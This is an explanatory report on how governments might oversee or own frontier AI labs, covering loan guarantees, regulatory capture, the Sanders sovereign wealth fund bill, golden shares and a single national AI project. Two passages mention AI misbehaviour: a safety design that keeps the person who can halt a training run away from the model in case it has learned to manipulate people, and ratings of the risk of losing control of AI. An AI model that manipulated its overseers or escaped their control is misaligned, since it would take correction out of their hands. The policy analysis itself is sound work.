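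Accidents also cost labs money. Customers who pay by usage supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. If a model wrecked a bank's records, the bank could stop paying almost at once, while Anthropic would still have to pay its computing bills. This gives Anthropic a real incentive to avoid accidents that customers notice, but much less incentive to prevent harm to outsiders. Customers can also leave just as fast if a rival releases a better model while Anthropic is still testing its own.

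### Reaching a lab through its backers

A government that doesn't fund a lab may still regulate the people who do. When Anthropic decided to list its shares, securities law made it publish 33 exhibits, including financing contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. No AI law had made that information public. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety record also risks lawsuits and penalties. But these rules cover what matters to investors, so they cover a danger to the public mainly if it could hurt the company. They also let companies black out terms they consider confidential and immaterial, and a lab that stays private can avoid most of these duties.

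Corporate law gave two states a hold on OpenAI in October 2025, when the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its conversion into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general obtained a commitment that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation could halt the release of a model, and that directors would consider only the mission, not profit, when deciding safety questions. OpenAI agreed because it wanted to raise money in a more conventional way, so the states had leverage over its funding even though the money was private. States rarely have this kind of leverage because a company rarely needs permission to restructure.

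Chips give the government a more lasting hold. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to sell advanced chips to firms in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if the buyers met security and reporting requirements. Officials could demand similar terms for a lab's data centres abroad. They have much less power over chips that a lab buys and uses in the United States, because export law does not normally require a licence for domestic sales.

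Data centres also need land, electricity and permits, and The Cairo Review lists power and permitting among the areas where labs need government support. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, on terms that included security standards. Trump revoked the order that July. On private land, local and state authorities usually decide, and they tend to worry about water, noise and electricity bills. A county that demanded safety tests on the AI models would probably exceed its legal powers, and the developer could build in another county.

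### The backstop dispute

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could help pay for the chips and data centres the company needed. Under a loan guarantee, taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower can't, so the lender charges less. After an outcry, Friar said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories.

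By guaranteeing a lab's debt, the government could get it to accept substantial safety conditions. Suppose the government guaranteed $42 billion, the size of Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom, and the lab's interest rate fell from 9% to 5%. The lab would save about $1.7 billion a year and would accept conditions costing up to that much. By comparison, the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million. The government could require containment rules like those a law on training might impose, and send inspectors into the data centres it had helped finance. US courts would probably accept such conditions if Congress authorised them, since they concern the funded project. The conditions could last as long as the loan, which might be ten years or more.

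A lab could also escape the safety conditions in a guarantee by borrowing elsewhere. In June 2009 ten large American banks repaid $68 billion of rescue money, partly to escape limits on executive pay. The safety conditions would need to still apply after early repayment, and a lab would want better terms in exchange for accepting that.

The government would have the most bargaining power when rescuing a lab that might otherwise go bankrupt. In March 2009 the Obama administration made General Motors' chief executive resign as a condition of further aid. But officials write rescue terms in a hurry, while worrying about jobs and markets, and a government that has lent a lab billions wants the lab to earn enough to repay the loan. An agency that could stop a dangerous training run might hesitate if stopping it would also make the lab default.

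Sacks's argument depends on labs failing one at a time. They share many suppliers and lenders, so a sudden fall in demand could hurt several at once, and the government would then find it hard to keep a promise not to help. If lenders expect a rescue anyway, the labs get cheaper credit without accepting any conditions. Congress could address this by setting minimum safety terms in advance for any support, including tax credits. OpenAI had asked the White House the previous month to extend a chip-factory tax credit to AI data centres.

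### When the government depends on the labs

Governments also depend on the labs. CAISI needs them to provide models to test, and Anthropic has promised it staff and computing power as well. Governments rely on the industry for economic growth too. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although he thought other parts of the economy would have grown faster without the boom. Officials who fear a recession have a reason to be lenient with the companies behind that investment.

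In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) study the risk of regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Lobbying that leads to a good rule therefore doesn't count as capture. In the best-known version of the theory, established companies push for strict rules to keep out newcomers. The 17 experts they interviewed, from universities, government and civil society, worried more about weak regulation or none at all.

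| How industry influences AI policy | Experts who raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| **Setting the agenda**, including standards and ways of measuring risk | 15 |
| **Direct advocacy** to policymakers | 13 |
| **Influence over academics** and their research | 10 |
| **Control of information** that officials need | 9 |

These numbers record what the experts noticed and don't measure how often capture occurred. The researchers interviewed no one from industry, and people there might have described the same meetings as useful technical advice. Even so, control of information fits the later Fable 5 case, in which officials reportedly learned of the problem from Amazon and then relied partly on Anthropic's cooperation to check the repair.

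Political spending has also grown. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, so AI money now funds both sides of the debate over regulation.

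A clear case of capture is still difficult to identify. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models after industry groups lobbied against the bill. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, that would be capture only if the ban would have served the public and the lobbying caused its removal. Governor Hochul may instead have thought the state could not enforce the ban well.

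The study's main remedy is to give governments and independent researchers more technical capacity of their own, with funding that doesn't come from industry. Congress could instead fund CAISI through a compulsory fee on all frontier labs, pooled like drug-review fees, so that the testers don't have to rely on any one lab's help.

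## What would public ownership of AI labs add?

Even if Congress funded CAISI well, its testers would see only what a lab chose to show them or what a law let them demand. An owner can look at anything and decides what to do when no rule or contract applies. In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI all raised the idea of the US government owning part of the frontier labs. Others have proposed nationalization, which transfers a company, or control of it, from private owners to the state. The proposals range from giving the government shares that carry no power over the labs to creating a single national AI project.

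### Shares without control

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Owning these shares therefore doesn't help officials find out what is happening inside the company.

The government may even have lost some leverage in the deal. It paid for its shares with $5.7 billion in grants for chip factories and $3.2 billion for a military chip programme, all of which it had already awarded to Intel. It also cancelled the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion of earlier grants, while the shares gave it almost no say in how Intel is run. One term could still influence Intel's decisions. The government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which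 makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%.

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI's Sam Altman had first pitched the idea to him in early 2025 (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The talks were mainly about companies volunteering shares, whose returns would fund public purposes such as payments to households. Trump thought that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're going to like it better".

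The Financial Times reported that by July Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to the US government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) describes the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure over the risks of AI models and how profits are shared. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

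At OpenAI's recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, but an ordinary shareholder with 5% of the votes can't inspect a model or delay its release.

Even a tiny shareholding can give a government power over a company if it comes with veto rights. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to halt most work at an Illinois plant, reportedly after the commerce secretary warned that Trump would use the veto. A golden share in an AI lab could carry a veto over training runs. But the government got its share in US Steel because it could have blocked the merger, and labs seldom need that kind of permission.

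Owning a large stake doesn't guarantee that the government knows about a company's safety problems either. In the financial crisis the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for a stake of roughly 60%, and eventually lost about $10 billion, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). Throughout the government's ownership, some GM employees knew that a faulty ignition switch could turn off a moving car and disable its airbags. The government, which had chosen to stay out of daily management, didn't find the defect as an owner, and its highway regulator, NHTSA, missed it too. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

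### Half of the votes

Senator Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the government real voting power. It would tax companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI, payable in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. A tax on later share issues would keep the government's stake at 50%.

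A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors for each company's board. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. These directors would have to promote public safety, along with workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. They could sacrifice profits to do so, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

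These directors would see far more than federal testers do now. Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, whose law lets directors inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to their job. They could ask about a model while it was still in training, months before the White House framework would apply to it.

The government's directors would have less power to stop things, because half of the votes is not a majority. The bill takes half of every class of shares, so Anthropic would have to issue a second share like the one that gives its founders 50.1% of the general vote. If the two shares split that 50.1% evenly, the government would have 25.05% of the vote from its founder share and 24.95% from ordinary shares, or exactly half. It could defeat any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. On an evenly divided board, its directors could refuse to approve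 a budget or a new data centre, but they would need to persuade at least one other director to make managers hold back a model.

According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. One clause of the bill could hinder this, because it forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any manner that has the effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. The best use of holding half of every lab would be to slow them all at once, so that none fell behind the others, but a lab that objected could argue that the clause bans this. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* raises the opposite concern, that government directors with identical goals would end up coordinating the industry despite the clause.

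The bill also does not guarantee that the commission will have safety expertise. Sanders's summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says one member will have expertise in AI safety. The bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former lab executive could fill the seat after two years away from the industry.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. A legislature could transfer more control without taking any shares. In Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed proposed that the public appoint or elect a majority of the directors, 50% plus one, at every frontier lab. The government would own no shares that could lose value when these directors delayed a model.

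### Full ownership and a single project

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the government to own whole labs, but only if investors abandon them first. They would split each failed company in two. A public body similar to a national laboratory would do the research, and something like a local or regional utility would run the computers. Congress would oversee the research, and the agencies would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. The essay appeared in August 2026, and three months later Anthropic's record share offering made it seem unlikely that investors would abandon the labs.

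Under full ownership, the head of a public lab could move 200 engineers from a consumer product to a safety problem, or drop a line of research that nobody had thought to ban. But Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to become open. If that means publishing the weights, the agency would lose control of each model on release.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some kind of project to build human-level or better AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might not need to buy the labs. They could join through contracts like the ones it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and their core researchers would move to a secure site. In early December 2026 the labs were still competing with one another.

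Hastings-Woodhouse works out how to make a single project safer, without recommending one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to forbid training at a new scale or a new internal use of a model. Staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before the main training run, after it, before internal use, and before giving the model access to more systems or computing power. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

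Any researcher, however junior, could halt a training run through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Increasingly senior staff would have to approve keeping the run halted. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight safety case for very advanced AI, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

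Most of these rules would also work at a private lab if Congress imposed them, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules bind private reactor owners.

### Control without ownership

China steers its AI companies closely without owning the leading ones. DeepSeek's founder also runs the hedge fund that financed it, and Alibaba has shareholders around the world. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules also require models to uphold "core socialist values". In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. That is more say than the US government has with 9.9% of Intel. These controls have been aimed more at political content than at accidents, so China's close control of its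 labs is not evidence that they are safe.

The United States has taken some steps towards soft nationalization, meaning growing state control over companies that stay privately owned. In a typical forecast, officials add powers one at a time as their security worries grow. They might start with reporting rules, then station staff in the labs, and later approve customers, training runs or senior appointments. Full nationalization would be a last resort. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the export-control letter about Fable 5 and the unpublished White House framework all fit this pattern. Officials took these steps without buying shares or getting a new law from Congress, and could drop them just as easily.

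A public lab that competes with private ones would have no power over them, but it would teach the government how models work. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) argues that regulators can't get practical experience with models from a distance. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that was well behind the best commercial models. The paper warns that a public model risks irrelevance if it isn't competitive, but suggests it could still build expertise. Engineers who had seen a large training run go wrong would make better inspectors, even if few people used their model.

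| | What officials could newly see | What they could stop | Could a statute do as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intel-style stake** | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, with a simple reporting rule |
| **5% of each lab** | What other shareholders see | Nothing alone | Yes, and a tax could raise the money |
| **Golden share** | Whatever its terms allow | Decisions listed in its terms | Yes, through a licence |
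| **Half of the stock** | Board papers and plans | Whatever needs a majority vote | Mostly, with inspectors and premarket approval |
| **Full ownership** | Everything | Everything, and they could redirect staff | It could stop the same things but hardly redirect staff |
| **Single project** | Everything | Everything, including racing between American labs | It could slow the race but not end it |
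| **Competing public lab** | How its own models work | Its own work only | No, because a law can't supply experience |

### The arguments for ownership

The most direct benefit would be control over models before release. Suppose engineers see a half-trained model behaving in a way that no rule covers. An inspector would need a legal power that fitted the case, and the lab could challenge its use in court, whereas an owner could order the engineers to stop. Congress could narrow this difference by giving a regulator a broad emergency power to halt training, and the draft SAFE AI Act would already put government evaluators inside the labs. Even then, an owner would be better placed to decide what the lab should do instead.

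Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single national project could set one threshold for pausing, without worrying that the least careful company would then take the lead. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, citing that worry. But a law that set the same threshold for every American lab would also remove much of the worry. Neither would bind foreign labs, and a national project might alarm other governments into starting their own.

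Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a US national project would make the race between countries worse. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction on its present course. They rate four dangers under different arrangements:

| | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or similar |
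|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light regulation of private labs** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **US national project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **International ability to halt AI** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

According to these ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, a national project would keep dangerous models away from terrorists but leave the risk of losing control as high as before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint project of companies, the United States and its allies. Belfield expects this to be safer and less threatening than a purely national project, though it would still leave out China.

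One argument for public ownership is security, because a stolen model is dangerous whoever built it. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs or disloyal insiders, let alone the best foreign spies. A state project could vet everyone, cut its computers off from the internet and call on the intelligence agencies. But government secrecy can also fail. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb while the Army was guarding the site. Belfield also thinks regulators could write strict security standards for private labs, and the intelligence agencies could help the labs comply. That would provide much of the security benefit of public ownership, though spies would have several targets instead of one.

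Supporters also say public ownership would make AI answerable to voters. A federal agency has to respect constitutional rights that don't bind a private company, and Sanders's commission would publish its votes every quarter.

A secret project would offer much less accountability. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime waste, asked about a mysterious plant, which was part of the Manhattan Project, and dropped the matter when the war secretary told him it was secret. Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before he approved the use of the bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving an AI project its own inspector general and protecting staff who report dangers, but a government that wanted secrecy could classify much of what they found.

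### The arguments against

Several critics object that the state would profit from the labs it regulates. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* warns that the government would be regulator, customer and shareholder at once. American Action Forum expects companies to use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

The government already has a financial interest in the labs through taxes. At the federal rate of 21%, it collects $21 from every $100 of taxable profit. If a lab paid out the remaining $79 to its shareholders, a 5% stake would bring the government another $4 and a 50% stake another $39.50. A small stake would therefore add little to the existing conflict of interest, while the 50% stake in Sanders's bill would nearly triple the government's financial interest.

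The senator's office estimates that the fund could at first pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. If a safety delay cut the value of the shares by 10%, each person would get about $100 less, and many would blame the regulator.

A government can reduce this conflict by separating the two roles. Norway owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, and since 2004 the agency that oversees safety in the industry has been separate from the one that manages the country's oil resources. This separation would be easier to copy with a partly state-owned lab than with a secret military project, where the same president would command both the lab and the people checking it.

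The fear of political misuse is harder to answer. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, predicted that a government-controlled AI would "curate reality", spy on Americans and tie public benefits to approved behaviour. Ma reports that Sacks thought conservatives would be the victims. People on the left have the same fear about the present administration. If the government had owned Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute, officials could have removed Claude's limit on mass surveillance with an order, and the public might never have heard about it.

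Supporters can reply that a few executives already hold this power, and nobody elected them. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar point but puts the concentration of power outside the paper's scope, a large omission from a plan for a single project. Sanders's bill would let the president dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove officials with similar protection from other agencies while their cases continued. A better safeguard would be a law that banned particular government uses of AI, whoever owned the model, and let outsiders sue to enforce it.

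Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies discover what works by competing, and that officials would replace this competition with political choices. He opposes both equity stakes and outright ownership, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His objection is strongest against a single project, because no American rival could show that its managers had bet on the wrong method. Slower progress would please some safety advocates but might let foreign labs catch up. Schneier and Sanders put Chinese and open-source developers only a few months behind the leaders, and merging several companies could easily take longer than that.

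The safety of a public lab, like that of other state-run projects, would depend more on whether someone outside its management could stop the work than on who owned it.

### Legal authority and compensation

A president probably can't nationalize a lab without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he lacked the authority. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power and decided against it. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

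The Defense Production Act let presidents requisition property until that power lapsed in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. The law covers "articles or materials", and no court has decided whether an AI model is either. Even if it applied, the government could run the plant to get what it ordered but would not own the company.

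Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, when it takes private property. Sanders's bill tries to avoid this by calling the transfer a tax. The labs would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that making raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year, was a taking and that the government had to pay. The raisin programme was not a tax, and courts usually give Congress wide freedom to tax. But a tax that a small group of companies can pay only in voting shares would be very unusual, so the outcome is hard to predict.

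A company that volunteered its shares would have no claim to compensation. Even then, Congress would at least have to create a fund and name an agency to hold the shares, according to American Action Forum's *AI*.

### Money and staff

The senator's office valued half of the companies covered by his bill at about $7 trillion in June 2026. If a court made the government pay that, it would owe 36 times what federal agencies committed to all research and development in fiscal 2024. The bill covers chip makers and data-centre companies as well as labs, so a narrower takeover would be cheaper, but OpenAI alone would cost about $1.25 trillion. A buyer would also take on the lab's debts and contracts, including Anthropic's large computing commitments. Waiting for a lab to fail, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, would cut the price and might let a bankruptcy court cancel some of the contracts.

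A government could buy a lab's weights and computers, but the researchers could still leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign and follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. Schneier and Sanders would put staff on civil-service pay and accept that some would go elsewhere. For most federal employees, that pay is capped at around $200,000 a year, while the best AI researchers earn many times as much.

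Many of the labs' employees are also foreign citizens, who generally can't get an American security clearance. A secret project would lose them even if they wanted to stay. Some might go home and work for a rival.

The government could avoid the pay scale by hiring a contractor to run the lab, as it did with the University of California at Los Alamos. During the war, many physicists joined for modest salaries because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. AI researchers might also accept lower pay in an emergency. Otherwise the government would have to match other labs' offers and bargain with the staff much as it now bargains with the companies.
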